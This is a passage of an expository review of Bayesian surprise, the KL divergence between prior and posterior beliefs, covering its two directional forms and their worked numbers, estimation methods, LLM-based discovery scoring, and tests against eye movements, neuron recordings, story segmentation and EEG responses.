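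Counts need a different pair of distributions. Itti and Baldi gave the example of a neuron whose "hypotheses" are the possible average rates of the spikes it receives. If the spikes arrive independently at a rate λ, the count x in one interval follows a Poisson distribution. The conjugate prior for λ is a Gamma distribution with shape α and rate β. Its mean is α/β, and observing x changes it to Gamma(α+x, β+1). Averaging the log likelihood over this posterior and applying the first identity gives

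KL(posterior‖prior) = xψ(α+x) − log [Γ(α+x)/Γ(α)] + α log [(β+1)/β] − (α+x)/(β+1)

where Γ is the gamma function. The other direction is

KL(prior‖posterior) = log [Γ(α+x)/Γ(α)] − xψ(α) − (α+x) log [(β+1)/β] + α/β

With the prior Gamma(10,2), the expected count is 5. Observing five spikes gives a surprise of 0.037 nats in the posterior-weighted form, observing ten gives 0.56, and observing none gives 0.72. Zero spikes and ten spikes shift the expected rate by the same amount, to 3.3 and 6.7 respectively, but the decrease is proportionally larger. A system that responds to surprise can therefore react as strongly to a missing signal as to an extra one.

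### Why the direction matters

Baldi thought the asymmetry of the KL divergence does not matter in most cases. He was right about small updates. If every probability changes by only a small fraction of itself, both forms are close to half the sum of (change)²/prior, and they agree in the table under Beta(1000,200). They give different values when beliefs change a lot in a single update, as when an observer with a flat prior learns the results of many tosses at once, exactly half of them successes.

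| Number of tosses | Prior-weighted, in nats | Posterior-weighted, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.07 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 28.6 | 1.59 |
| 1,000 | 304 | 2.73 |

The posterior-weighted form measures how much the range of plausible biases has narrowed. Ten times as much data narrows the range by a factor of about √10, which adds roughly ½ log 10, or 1.15 nats. This logarithmic growth fits the 1/N decline during learning, because successive gains of 1/(2N) add up to about ½ log N.

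The prior-weighted form gives biases near 0 and 1 as much weight as any others. The data have already ruled these biases out, but each further toss makes them even less probable and adds to the total surprise. The total grows by about 0.307 nats per toss, which is the KL divergence between the observed frequencies and each possible bias, averaged over the prior. Baldi reported linear growth in all his worked cases and described it as a property of surprise, but it results from the direction of KL divergence he chose. It also disappears if the observer updates after every toss. If successes and failures alternate, the prior-weighted surprises from a hundred separate updates add up to only 2.6 nats, compared with 28.6 for a single update on all hundred tosses.

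The two forms differ most when an observation rules out a hypothesis completely. The posterior-weighted form gives that hypothesis no weight, but the prior-weighted form divides by its posterior probability of zero and becomes infinite, however implausible the hypothesis was to begin with. The prior-weighted form gives a surprise of 2.5 bits for the number plate 1234 and an infinite surprise for 3817, because seeing 3817 proves that the owner did not choose it, so it ranks the dull plate above the striking one.

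The problem also arises, in a milder form, with television snow. Suppose an ordinary programme would produce a particular frame of snow 2^1000 times less often than a failed signal would. The prior-weighted surprise at the first frame is then about 980 bits, and a larger ratio would raise it further. The posterior-weighted surprise stays at 20 bits, because it cannot exceed minus the logarithm of the smallest prior probability.

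The two forms also have different averages. In the two-coin example, the posterior-weighted form averages 0.147 bits, which is the mutual information between coin and toss, while the prior-weighted form averages 0.170 bits. Baldi noted that the average of his prior-weighted form is the mutual information with its two distributions swapped, so realised surprises average to Lindley's measure of an experiment only in the posterior-weighted form.

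There are reasons to choose either direction. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compares a language model's beliefs during a series of experiments with the exact Bayesian probabilities, and weights the comparison by the exact probabilities. This weighting heavily penalises a model for discarding a hypothesis that is still viable, which the paper treats as a worse mistake in science than keeping a refuted one for too long. The prior-weighted form of surprise has a similar emphasis because it is large when observers give up what they used to believe, whereas the posterior-weighted form is large when they come to believe what they had thought unlikely.

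Both forms are called "Bayesian surprise". Itti and Baldi switched to the posterior-weighted form in 2005 without comment. That form also appears in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*; *Active Fovea-Based Vision Through Computationally-Effective Model-Based Prediction*; *Seeing the Error in My “Bayes”*, which compares children's changes of belief with the widening of their pupils; and *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance*, which scores answers to questions. *Quantifying Concordance in Cosmology* uses the same divergence but reserves the word "surprise" for the gap between its observed and expected values. Modirshanechi and colleagues use the prior-weighted form, which they attribute to both the 2002 paper and Baldi's later work with Itti. *Neural surprise in somatosensory Bayesian learning* also uses the prior-weighted form, to analyse brain recordings. *Modeling the arousal potential* uses both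 forms but calls only the posterior-weighted one Bayesian surprise. Comparing values from two papers therefore requires checking which formula each uses, especially when the updates are large.

### The claim of uniqueness

Itti and Baldi described their definition as "the only consistent formulation under minimal axiomatic assumptions", a claim Baldi and Itti (2005) repeated in *Attention*. They start from the premises that surprise requires uncertainty, since nothing can surprise an observer who can predict everything, and that it depends on what a particular observer expects. They then appeal to a result in the foundations of probability that Bayesian reasoning is the only consistent way to reason under uncertainty. In Bayesian reasoning, data turn a prior into a posterior. A definition of surprise must therefore involve both, and surprise must be zero if they are the same.

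Even if we accept every step, this shows only that surprise should be some measure of the difference between the two distributions. Itti and Baldi chose the KL divergence for its well-known theoretical advantages. The one they named is that its value does not depend on how the hypotheses are described, but many other measures share that advantage. They include the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, and the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which Baldi had used in 2002. His paper that year began with an unspecified distance d, and Modirshanechi and colleagues note that other distances would give similar measures of surprise.

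The choice of measure affects the results. Suppose one observer's belief in a hypothesis rises from 50% to 60% and another's rises from 1% to 11%. Total variation is 0.1 in both cases, but the posterior-weighted KL divergence is 0.029 bits for the first observer and 0.244 bits for the second, more than eight times as much. The premises about uncertainty and expectation don't seem able to settle which answer is right.

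A stronger argument for the KL divergence dates from 1999, when DeWeese and Meister showed that specific surprise is the only score of its kind that is never negative and averages to the mutual information (see the previous section). This argument singles out a formula only if the score must average to the mutual information, which Itti and Baldi did not include among their assumptions. That requirement would also exclude Baldi's 2002 definition.

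Itti and Baldi also gave surprise its own unit, the "wow". One wow is the surprise for a single hypothesis when its probability doubles, so the number of wows is log₂ [P(M|D)/P(M)]. After tails in the two-coin example, belief in type B rises by a factor of 1.67, which is 0.74 wows, and belief in type A falls to a third, which is −1.58 wows. Weighting these by the posterior gives a total of 0.350 wows, the same number as in bits because both units use logarithms to base 2. The separate name only distinguishes surprise from Shannon information, since a frame of television snow may carry hundreds of thousands of bits of information but hardly any surprise.

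### Estimating surprise without a formula

Baldi and Itti (2010) state in *Of bits and wows* that surprise often has an exact formula for distributions from the exponential family, a large group that includes the Beta, Gaussian and Gamma. Other cases need a numerical approximation. In 2002, Baldi had expected that most realistic problems would need Monte Carlo methods, which replace an average over all hypotheses with an average over a random sample of them.

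The simplest version draws n hypotheses from the prior and calculates how probable each one makes the data. Dividing each likelihood by their total gives each hypothesis's share of the posterior, w, and the posterior-weighted surprise is approximately Σ w log(nw). This estimate is zero when all the shares are equal and reaches its maximum, log n, when one hypothesis has the entire share. With a thousand draws, it therefore cannot exceed 6.9 nats, or 10 bits. A simulated television viewer with a thousand hypotheses would probably have none in which the signal fails, and so would miss the 20 bits of surprise at the onset of snow. The prior-weighted form has no such upper limit, but its estimate depends heavily on the few hypotheses that fit the data worst, so it can vary a lot from one run to the next.

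Particle filters extend this method to a stream of observations. The filter keeps a set of weighted hypotheses, called particles, and reweights them after each observation. To save computing time, it occasionally copies particles with high weights and drops those with low weights. Reweighting alone cannot bring back a dropped hypothesis, even if later data strongly support it. The filter then underestimates the surprise at the moment when an observer with a full set of hypotheses would change its mind.

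A variational approximation avoids sampling. It looks within a simple family of distributions, often Gaussians, for the member q closest to the true posterior, and the surprise is then KL(q‖prior). *Modeling the arousal potential* sets out the quantity that such methods minimise, the free energy:

F = KL(q‖prior) − Σ q(M) log P(D|M)

The free energy equals the Shannon surprise plus KL(q‖posterior). If q matches the posterior, the extra term is zero and KL(q‖prior) is the Bayesian surprise. Otherwise the estimate is off, and more computing time will not correct it because the family of distributions from which q is chosen does not contain the posterior. For example, suppose the prior is flat and two separate explanations fit the data equally well. A single Gaussian will usually fit only one of them, which overstates the surprise by about log 2, or 0.69 nats.

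Neural networks that learn to generate images often use this approach. *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (2023) tested networks on pairs of video sequences, one physically possible and one not, and compared the surprise each produced. Its main measure was the improbability of the images. It repeated the analysis with the KL divergence between prior and posterior and found only slight differences. The prior and posterior were over hypotheses about the hidden state of the scene. The network's weights, which hold what it has learned about physics, stayed fixed, so this kind of surprise can be large even when the network learns nothing that carries over to the next video.

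A common shortcut for uncertainty about the weights themselves is to train an ensemble of networks on the same data from different random starting points and treat them as a sample from the posterior. Ensembles are usually small because training each network takes a lot of compute. With five equally weighted networks, the measured surprise can be at most log 5, or about 1.6 nats. The networks also share a design and a training set, so they may all make the same errors, and their agreement can then be mistaken for certainty.

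*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that proposes hypotheses about a dataset, tests them by running code and looks for results that change a language model's answers about whether the hypotheses are true. The program queries the model n times about each hypothesis, then n more times after giving it the results. The first set of answers updates a flat Beta(1,1) to give the prior, and the second set updates that prior to give the posterior. The surprise is the posterior-weighted KL divergence between prior and posterior.

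This makes the surprise depend on how many times the program queries the model. If the model answers "true" three times out of ten before the results and nine times out of ten afterwards, the surprise is 1.8 nats. With nine out of 30 before and 27 out of 30 afterwards, it is 5.5 nats, although the proportion of "true" answers has changed by the same amount. There is some surprise even if the results don't change that proportion. With five "true" answers out of ten both times, the surprise is 0.08 nats, because the second set of answers makes the Beta distribution narrower.

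The program guards against that by counting a surprise only if the average belief crosses 0.5. But the posterior pools both sets of answers. If a model answers "true" one time in ten at first and eight times in ten later, its estimated belief ends at 10/22, or 0.45, and the program records no surprise despite the large change in answers. Despite these oddities, the scores have some connection with human judgement. In a study of more than 500 hypotheses, experts were also surprised by about two thirds of the discoveries that the program had counted as surprising.

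The choice of prior caused a larger error. The program asked for the model's prior belief in each hypothesis without mentioning earlier results, so a result could count as surprising even when earlier discoveries implied it. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, corrected this by first showing the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results. More than half of the original surprises disappeared and some new ones appeared, for a net fall of about 37.5%. They also replaced the KL divergence with the plain difference between the two average beliefs and counted any change of at least 0.3 as a surprise. This removes the dependence on the number of answers, but it treats a rise from 1% to 31% the same as one from 50% to 80%.

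### Choosing the hypotheses

Every method above takes the hypotheses as given, and different hypotheses can give a completely different result. Snow is boring to a viewer whose only question is whether the signal has failed. A viewer who thinks the television is stuck on one unknown picture, with every picture equally likely, has 2^307,200 hypotheses instead of two. The first frame eliminates all but one and brings 307,200 bits of Bayesian surprise. The frame has likelihood 1 under the surviving hypothesis, so the posterior average in the first identity is zero and Bayesian surprise equals Shannon surprise.

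Making the question coarser never increases the surprise. An observer with a flat prior who sees fifty successes in a hundred tosses has a posterior-weighted surprise of 1.59 nats about the exact bias. If that observer only wants to know whether the coin favours heads, the same tosses produce zero surprise, because the probability that it does is one half both before and after. Both values are correct for their respective questions, so a researcher who fits surprise to someone's behaviour has to guess which question that person had in mind.

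Low surprise is also no evidence that the hypotheses are good. Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails for twenty tosses, starting with heads. An observer who considers only fixed biases concludes that the coin is roughly fair. The twenty results together produce 0.84 nats of surprise, and further tosses will produce less and less. If the observer had given a probability of one in a thousand to the hypothesis that the coin alternates, starting with heads, the same results would have produced 6.9 nats and made that hypothesis almost certain. Baldi acknowledged that the whole class of models may still need replacing when data stop being surprising, but he had no formal account of how an observer decides that it does.

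## Tests on eye movements and visual neurons since 2005

Laurent Itti, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, and Baldi tested whether surprise attracts the eye. No one can list everything a person believes while watching television, so they used a model based on very simple beliefs about each small patch of the picture instead of the viewer's own beliefs.

### A map of surprise

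The model passes every patch of every frame through 72 feature detectors, which are modelled on neurons early in the visual system and respond to colour, orientation, motion and similar properties. For each detector at each place, it keeps a probability distribution over the detector's average output. A new frame changes these distributions, and the size of the change is the surprise at that place. Combining the surprise values from all the detectors gives a map of surprise across the frame, which changes over time.

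JeVois' *Surprise-based surveillance camera*, a tutorial for a small programmable camera, describes a simplified version of the procedure. It treats a detector's output as a Poisson spike count with a Gamma belief about its average, as in the previous section. For each frame, the program first multiplies the Gamma distribution's α and β by 0.95. This keeps the expected output, α/β, the same but makes the belief less certain, as if the program had lost a twentieth of its evidence. The program then adds the new output to α and 1 to β, and computes the KL divergence of the updated distribution from the one just before this addition. The updated distribution becomes the starting belief for the next frame.

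Suppose a flicker detector covers a patch of blank wall and has a steady output of 2. A light in the patch then starts to blink, and the output jumps to 10 and stays there until the blinking stops.

| Frame | Output | Expected output | Surprise, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blinking | 2 | 2.0 | 0.0007 |
| 1st frame of blinking | 10 | 2.0 | 0.685 |
| 2nd | 10 | 2.4 | 0.527 |
| 11th | 10 | 5.2 | 0.104 |
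| 31st | 10 | 8.3 | 0.009 |
| Blinking stops, much later | 2 | 10.0 | 0.156 |

At 60 frames a second, the surprise from a blinking light falls to about 1% of its initial value within half a second, although the detector remains just as active. Surprise rises again when the blinking stops. A map based on outliers would highlight the light the whole time, because the light keeps differing from the wall around it.

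The forgetting step is essential because it makes β settle at 20, which keeps the model sensitive to change. Without it, β would grow by 1 with every frame, and after an hour of blank wall the first frame of blinking would produce only about 0.00007 nats of surprise.

JeVois tested the camera on an hour of surveillance video in which almost nothing happens. The program recorded a clip whenever the highest surprise in the frame crossed a threshold. It produced six clips of about 12 seconds. Five showed a passing boat or bird, and one was a false alarm. Ripples and moving leaves keep setting off ordinary motion detectors in such scenes.

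### Where people looked

Itti and Baldi first tried the model on two people's eye movements, in *A Principled Approach to Detecting Surprising Events in Video* (2005). The main experiment had eight observers, aged 23 to 32, and 50 clips totaling just over 25 minutes. The clips showed crowded outdoor scenes, video games and television, including news, sport and commercials. Four observers watched each clip while a camera tracked their right eye, recording 10,192 saccades, the eyes' rapid jumps from one place to another.

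Itti and Baldi compared surprise with five other measures, each computed as a map of the screen. Three measured static properties of the image: variation in brightness, the density of edges, and the entropy of the brightness values in a patch. The other two were motion and saliency, which is high at places that stand out from their surroundings. For each saccade, Itti and Baldi read off the map's value where the eye was about to land and at a random point on the screen. They then computed the KL divergence between the histograms of the two sets of values. This KL divergence scores the map and is separate from the one that defines surprise, which compares beliefs before and after new data.

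Surprise had the highest score of the six, nearly 20% above saliency and 60% above entropy, the best static measure. A map built from where the other three observers were looking scored even higher, so the model left some predictable behaviour unexplained. The differences were highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁰⁰), but the only variability the paper describes comes from redrawing the random points 100 times, so the p-values are weak evidence that other viewers or clips would give the same ranking.

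Itti and Baldi also reported how many saccades went to places more surprising than average, and how this changed when several observers chose the same place at the same time.

| Observers who agreed | Saccades | To places more surprising than average |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10,192 | 72% |
| At least two | 7,948 | 76% |
| At least three | 5,565 | 80% |
| All four | 2,951 | 84% |

All six measures did better when observers agreed, but the three that respond to change improved about 4.5 times as steeply as the static ones. Agreement might mean only one place looked different at that moment, or that only one thing mattered to anyone following the scene. The experiment does not separate these explanations, which would often both apply.

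Itti and Baldi called surprise the "strongest known attractor of human attention" in one version of the abstract, but "a strong attractor" in the 2009 journal version. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, since they had compared surprise with only five alternatives.

### What counts as chance

The chance level for the 72% figure is below 50%, because surprise maps have a few high values and many close to zero, which puts the average above the median. Suppose a tenth of the screen has a surprise of 1 nat and the rest has none. The mean is then 0.1 nats, and a random point exceeds it only 10% of the time. A figure of 72% would be much more impressive against that chance level than against 50%.

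The scores may also be too high, because people tend to look at the middle of a screen and camera operators tend to put the action there. If the surprising tenth of the screen filled 40% of its central area, a viewer who stared at the centre and ignored the picture would reach 40%. Itti and Baldi spread their random points evenly over the screen, so some of the apparent success of every map could come from viewers' habit of looking at the centre. The ranking of the six measures is less affected than the scores, but it could still be distorted if some measures respond more to the centre than others.

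*A probabilistic tour of visual attention and gaze shift computational models* (Boccignone, 2016) describes work by Tatler and Vincent in which a model based only on how far and in which directions eyes usually move, with no information about the image, predicted eye movements better than models based on saliency.

Baldi and Itti used a clearer scale in 2010. Their score is in effect the probability that a place someone looked at has a higher map value than a comparison point, so a map with no information scores 0.5. Surprise scored 0.7, compared with 0.6 for a simple contrast measure and 0.8 for predicting one observer from others. Surprise was therefore two thirds of the way from chance to the agreement between observers. A map that was brightest in the middle could still score above 0.5 if the comparison points were spread evenly, because people tend to look at the centre. Many later studies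 avoid this by taking the comparison points from where people looked in other videos.

### Low-level beliefs

Even a perfect score would not show that the brain computes a KL divergence. Itti and Baldi count it as an advantage that stretching or compressing the values on a map does not change its score. But this also means the score cannot distinguish surprise from any other quantity that ranks places in the same order.

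The JeVois version has a very close substitute. For an output x and an expected output m, its surprise is approximately

KL ≈ (x − m)² / m × β / [2(β + 1)²]

where β is the value after the forgetting step. Because the program forgets at a constant rate, β settles at 19 and the last factor is the same everywhere. What remains is the squared prediction error divided by the expected output. For the first frame of blinking, the approximation gives 0.76 nats instead of 0.685, and for the frame when the blinking stops, 0.152 instead of 0.156. A detector that compared each input with a running average, without any probabilities, would therefore produce almost the same map. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to vary how confident the observer is while keeping the size of the error constant.

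The model's beliefs also differ greatly from the viewer's. If a door opens and a person walks in, the pixels change and the map's values rise, but viewers may be looking because it is a person. Boccignone argues that the effect of low-level salience on gaze is probably a correlation of this kind, and gives an example in which viewers consistently look at two faces that a saliency model misses. Surprise about pixels has the same weakness, since it would be equally high whether a stranger or the person everyone is waiting for walked into the room.

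The definition of Bayesian surprise allows for richer beliefs. *SPIKE-RL* (2025) has a video-language model write hypotheses about what is happening in a clip and assign them probabilities before and after each new stretch of video. It uses the resulting surprise to choose which frames to analyze more closely. The system was built to choose frames, but a similar measure might predict gaze better than the 2005 map.

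### Learned models of gaze

Since 2005, most researchers who want to predict gaze have switched from designing measures by hand to training neural networks on recorded eye movements. Their benchmarks usually leave out surprise, so it can be compared with the networks only indirectly, through saliency. *Video Saliency Prediction Using Enhanced Spatiotemporal Alignment Network* (2020) lists results for an early saliency model by Itti and several trained networks on test videos from the DIEM collection. Where people looked, the saliency map's values averaged 1.1 standard deviations above the map's mean, compared with about 2.4 for the better networks' maps. A 20% advantage for surprise over saliency would not close a gap that large, although the study that reported this advantage scored maps differently and the saliency model in the 2020 table uses only still images.

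Datasets have grown much larger. Moskalenko, Bryncev and colleagues (2026), in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Video Saliency Prediction*, provide 2,000 videos with data from more than 5,000 viewers, collected by tracking a computer mouse instead of the eyes. ViSAGE, a network with 6.9 billion parameters, was trained on these data. *Knowing When to Trust a Prior* (2026) tested ViSAGE and other networks on four other datasets. ViSAGE scored between 75.8% and 81.3% on a scale where 50% is chance and predicting that viewers look at the centre gives no advantage. It needed almost ten seconds per frame, whereas the simplified surprise model runs in real time on a small camera.

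Surprise depends entirely on change over time, so it also matters how much such change can explain where people look. In *Moving Forward with Video Saliency*, Agrawal, Wanner and colleagues (2026) tested 13 trained models, none based on surprise. They scored the models on a scale from 0%, for a model based only on people's general tendency to look at the centre, to 100%, for an estimate of the best possible prediction. On LEDOV, a popular collection of test videos, a model without motion information scored 56% and the best model with it scored 75%. Much of where people look in ordinary test videos can therefore be predicted from what is in the picture, without using what has just changed.

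Agrawal and colleagues then recorded gaze for 224 one-minute clips chosen for their action. On the validation and test clips, the static model fell to 13%, while the best model reached 58.5%. When they removed the motion by feeding the best model a repeated still frame, it dropped to 33%. Change over time therefore guides the eye in busy scenes, which supports the general idea behind the 2005 experiment but not its specific formula.

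Some of the gaze behaviour that the networks still fail to predict would also be hard to predict with a surprise map. Agrawal and colleagues found that viewers keep track of objects hidden behind something else, even though no pixel need change there. Viewers also make anticipatory saccades to places where something is about to happen. Realised surprise arises only after the event, so it can't explain these saccades, but expected information gain might.

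### Flashes in the superior colliculus

Recordings from neurons give more direct evidence of what the brain computes. The superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, helps direct the eyes, and many of its neurons respond less and less to a repeated flash. *Modeling adaptation responses in the superior colliculus using a Bayesian theory* (Berg, Boehnke and colleagues, 2007) compared this decline in two monkeys with Bayesian surprise, using recordings from 18 neurons near the surface of the colliculus and 36 in the layers below.

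The monkeys saw seven flashes in a row, each lasting 55 milliseconds. On 30% of trials the fourth flash was brighter, dimmer or missing. In the model, a belief about the stimulus grows with each flash and decays between flashes with a single time constant. Surprise is high for the first flash and then settles at a lower level, as the neurons' firing rates did. This surprise followed the peak response of the neurons near the surface in all conditions.

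An occasional flash of different brightness can distinguish between two explanations of the decline. In adaptation, a cell becomes less sensitive to its input, so a brighter flash should restore the response but a dimmer one should not. In habituation, an animal learns to ignore something irrelevant, so any noticeable change should restore the response. Boehnke, Berg and colleagues (2011), in *Visual adaptation and novelty responses in the superior colliculus*, found that the initial burst of firing changed as adaptation predicts. Their Bayesian model reproduced the burst's decline and correctly predicted the effects of the flash rate and of the rare changes in brightness.

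A dimmer flash does not restore the response, even though surprise also rises when an input falls below expectation. The surprise model still fits this result, probably because the darkness between flashes lowers the expected brightness. Even a dim flash is then brighter than expected, but by less than a normal one, so it causes less surprise.

The model did not account for a later part of the response. Some neurons that kept firing after the initial burst gave an extra signal when a flash was brighter or dimmer than usual. Boehnke and colleagues called this a novelty signal. An observer with beliefs about the sequence, not only about the recent level of light, would be surprised by both kinds of odd flash, so the failure might come from the choice of hypotheses rather than the measure.

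Fitting these cells' responses to flashes does not show that surprise is the only way to describe them. Several members of the same team later recorded from the colliculus while monkeys watched natural videos. In *Superior colliculus neurons encode a visual saliency map during free viewing*, White, Berg and colleagues (2017) interpreted the activity as a map of saliency, the measure that surprise had outperformed in 2005.

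### Missing flashes in the retina

Responses to unexpected events begin even earlier, in the eye. When a regular series of flashes stops, many retinal ganglion cells, the neurons that send signals from the eye to the brain, fire at about the time the next flash was due. Despotović, Joffrois and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding surprise by retinal ganglion cells*, tested whether this response grows with Shannon surprise, so their result does not directly support Baldi's measure.

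Researchers showed irregular sequences of dark flashes to the retina of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, with 120 milliseconds from the start of one flash to the next. They analysed the 48 of 114 recorded cells that responded to a missing flash. In their model, each cell's firing rate depends on the Shannon surprise of the latest flash or silence, given the cell's own estimates of how often flashes follow flashes and how often they follow silences.

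With fixed estimates, the model predicted the same response to a missing flash regardless of how many flashes came before it, but the recorded responses grew with that number. A model whose estimates change with recent experience reproduced this growth and fitted better than a fixed model with a longer memory and the same number of fitted parameters. The cells differed mainly in how strongly their initial estimates resisted change. Using only two parameters for each cell's prior reduced the model's correlation with the recordings by less than 10%.

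Bayesian surprise would grow too. Suppose a cell's model starts with a flat prior, Beta(1,1), for the chance that one flash follows another, and does not discount earlier observations.

| Flashes before the silence | Shannon surprise, in nats | Bayesian surprise, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 2.08 | 0.36 |

Shannon surprise keeps rising as the run gets longer, while Bayesian surprise levels off at 0.42 nats, so long runs could in principle distinguish the two measures. In the fitted model, however, older observations fade so quickly that a run of any length carries the weight of at most five observations, and Shannon surprise levels off too. The model also fits a separate gain and baseline for each cell, which would hide much of the remaining difference.

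Cells with stronger priors provide better evidence. Some had fitted priors equivalent to more than a thousand observations, so a single missing flash would barely change their estimates and would cause a Bayesian surprise of less than 0.001 nats. These cells still responded to the missing flash, which favours Shannon surprise for them, although a large enough gain could in theory amplify even a tiny change in their estimates.

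### Boundaries in stories

Listeners' judgements about stories, by contrast, favour Bayesian surprise. People divide experience into events, and one theory holds that they perceive a boundary when their predictions suddenly fail. *Bayesian Surprise Predicts Human Event Segmentation in Story Listening* (2023) tested this by asking people to mark the boundaries in three stories as they listened. The language model GPT-2 supplied a probability distribution for each next word. Boundaries coincided with brief rises in Bayesian surprise, but not in surprisal, the Shannon surprise of each word.

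"Bayesian surprise" has a looser meaning here, however. It is the KL divergence between GPT-2's successive forecasts of the next word, and those forecasts are about different words. After "the United", the model would put most of its probability on "States". When that word arrives, its surprisal is close to zero, but the forecast for the following word is completely different, so the KL divergence is large although the listener has learned almost nothing. The result shows that boundaries are associated with changes in what is likely to come next, which need not be changes in beliefs about a fixed set of hypotheses.

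Uncertainty is another candidate. *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* notes that prediction error and prediction uncertainty usually occur together in everyday activity, and that a listener who relied on uncertainty could start looking for clues before the next event began. *Event Segmentation In Story Listening Using Deep Language Models*, an earlier report of the story study, also measured this uncertainty as the entropy of GPT-2's predictions, but its preliminary results linked event boundaries to the KL divergence.

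## Belief change in brain recordings since 2008

Most studies of surprise in the human brain use a version of the oddball task. A participant hears a long series of mostly low tones with a few high ones while electrodes or a scanner record brain activity. The rare high tones evoke a larger response. This could reflect Shannon surprise, because high tones are improbable, or Bayesian surprise, because hearing one changes the listener's estimate of how common they are.

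Suppose one tone in five is high and a listener is learning this proportion from experience. The table shows both kinds of surprise, in nats, at three moments when the listener's estimate is exactly 20%.

| Observations behind the estimate | High tone, Shannon | High tone, Bayesian | Low tone, Shannon | Low tone, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.61 | 0.180 | 0.22 | 0.0120 |
| 50 | 1.61 | 0.039 | 0.22 | 0.0025 |
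| 200 | 1.61 | 0.010 | 0.22 | 0.0006 |

The high tone is more surprising than the low one by both measures at every stage. The measures differ only over time, because Shannon surprise stays the same while Bayesian surprise falls to about an eighteenth of its early value. Even this difference disappears if the listener gradually forgets, since the estimate then always rests on about the same number of recent tones. As with the coin of unknown bias, an event of probability P yields roughly (1 − P)/(2PN) nats of Bayesian surprise after N observations. Writing S for Shannon surprise in nats, 1/P equals e^S, so

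Bayesian surprise ≈ (e^S − 1) / (2N)

If N is constant, each measure rises whenever the other does, and both put the trials in the same order.

### Testing a measure trial by trial

Researchers try to tell the measures apart with model-based analysis. They choose a learning model, such as a Bayesian observer that counts tones, and run it on the sequence a participant heard. The model gives a probability for each tone just before it arrives and an updated set of beliefs just after. From these, researchers compute a surprise value for every trial, then use regression to test how well the values predict the brain's response on the same trials. They repeat this with other models and other measures and compare the fits, usually with a penalty for more flexible models.

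Researchers can record the response in several ways. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields around the head. Both are accurate to the millisecond but show only roughly where the activity arises. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen. It locates activity to within millimetres, but its signal lags several seconds behind the activity.

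Before the regression, researchers often rescale each set of surprise values to the same average and spread. If N is constant, this removes the factor 1/(2N) from the formula above, and the two measures then differ only in how they change with probability. A tone with a probability of 5% has 1.9 times the Shannon surprise of a tone with a probability of 20%, but 4.75 times the Bayesian surprise. The choice between the measures therefore depends on how much more strongly the brain responds to a very improbable stimulus than to a moderately improbable one.

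Surprise measures are hard to tell apart in a single trial. In *Neural surprise in somatosensory Bayesian learning*, Sam Gijsen and colleagues simulated experiments with noise 750 times as strong as the signal, about the level in their own EEG data. With 40 simulated participants and 4,000 trials each, they identified the correct measure in all 100 repetitions. The measures can be distinguished in principle, but many experiments have far fewer trials.

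### The P300

The P300 is a positive voltage that appears on the scalp roughly 300 milliseconds after a rare or important stimulus. In *On Quantifying Surprise* (1977), ten men heard high and low tones at nine probabilities, from 10% to 90%. The experiment was designed to measure how much the brain's response depends on a tone's overall probability and how much on the tones just before it. A learner that keeps updating its estimates combines both influences in one number.

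Mars and colleagues used such a learner in *Trial-by-trial fluctuations in the event-related electroencephalogram reflect dynamic changes* (2008). Participants pressed buttons in response to visual stimuli while the researchers recorded EEG. The learner's Shannon surprise explained trial-to-trial changes in the P300 better than the KL divergence or a model that only coded which stimulus had appeared.

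This result counts against Bayesian surprise only when paired with that particular learner, which tracked probabilities over long stretches of the experiment. With a long memory, Bayesian surprise soon becomes very small, as in the bottom row of the table, so it can't explain a P300 that stays large. A learner that forgets would keep making sizeable updates, and its Bayesian surprise might have fitted the P300 much better.

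The P300 also has at least two parts: the P3a, which is earlier and stronger towards the front of the head, and the P3b, which is later and stronger towards the back. Kolossa and colleagues reported in 2015 that the P3a follows Bayesian surprise and the P3b follows Shannon surprise. *An event-related potentials account of brain predictive coding* (Gómez, Arjona and colleagues, 2026) cites this division and two later papers that support it, but its own data do not reproduce it. Participants saw an arrow and then heard a tone in one ear. The arrow pointed to the correct side in 50%, 68% or 86% of trials, depending on the block. The researchers fitted a Bayesian learner to each person's reaction times and found that the learner's surprise values correlated with the EEG during both the P3a and the P3b.

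They call these values Bayesian surprise but describe them as a subjective probability inferred from the participant's behaviour, and they did not test a rival measure on the same trials. *Tracking the Time Course of Bayesian Inference With Event-Related Potentials*, an earlier report on this experiment, shows that the participants differed. For 19 of them, the fitted surprise rose sharply whenever the arrow was wrong, but for seven it hardly changed, so an average over both groups may not describe either one.

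Wessel and Huber (2019), in *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities*, linked Bayesian surprise to a P3 at the front and centre of the scalp in 55 people. Each trial began with a green circle and a beep. In a tenth of the 240 trials, a burst of birdsong replaced the beep, and in another tenth, a different coloured shape replaced the circle. The surprise value was the logarithm of the ratio of the frequency of unexpected cues up to and including the current trial to their frequency before it. If one of the first ten trials had an unexpected cue and the eleventh did too, the frequency rose from 1/10 to 2/11 and the surprise was 0.86 bits.

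This is only one of the logarithms that a KL divergence averages, although Wessel and Huber describe it as a KL divergence. The KL divergence between the two forecasts, 2/11 and 1/10, is 0.044 bits. For a learner with a flat prior over the frequency of unexpected cues, the same cue produces a Bayesian surprise of 0.27 bits.

The log ratio also changes differently over the experiment. After k unexpected cues, the next one scores just under log₂(1 + 1/k), almost regardless of how many ordinary trials came in between. The score is close to 1 bit for the second unexpected cue, 0.58 for the third and 0.06 for the twenty-fourth. Because it depends mostly on the number of earlier unexpected cues, any response that fades with repetition would fit it. When Wessel and Huber included the ordinary trials, the fit became much worse.

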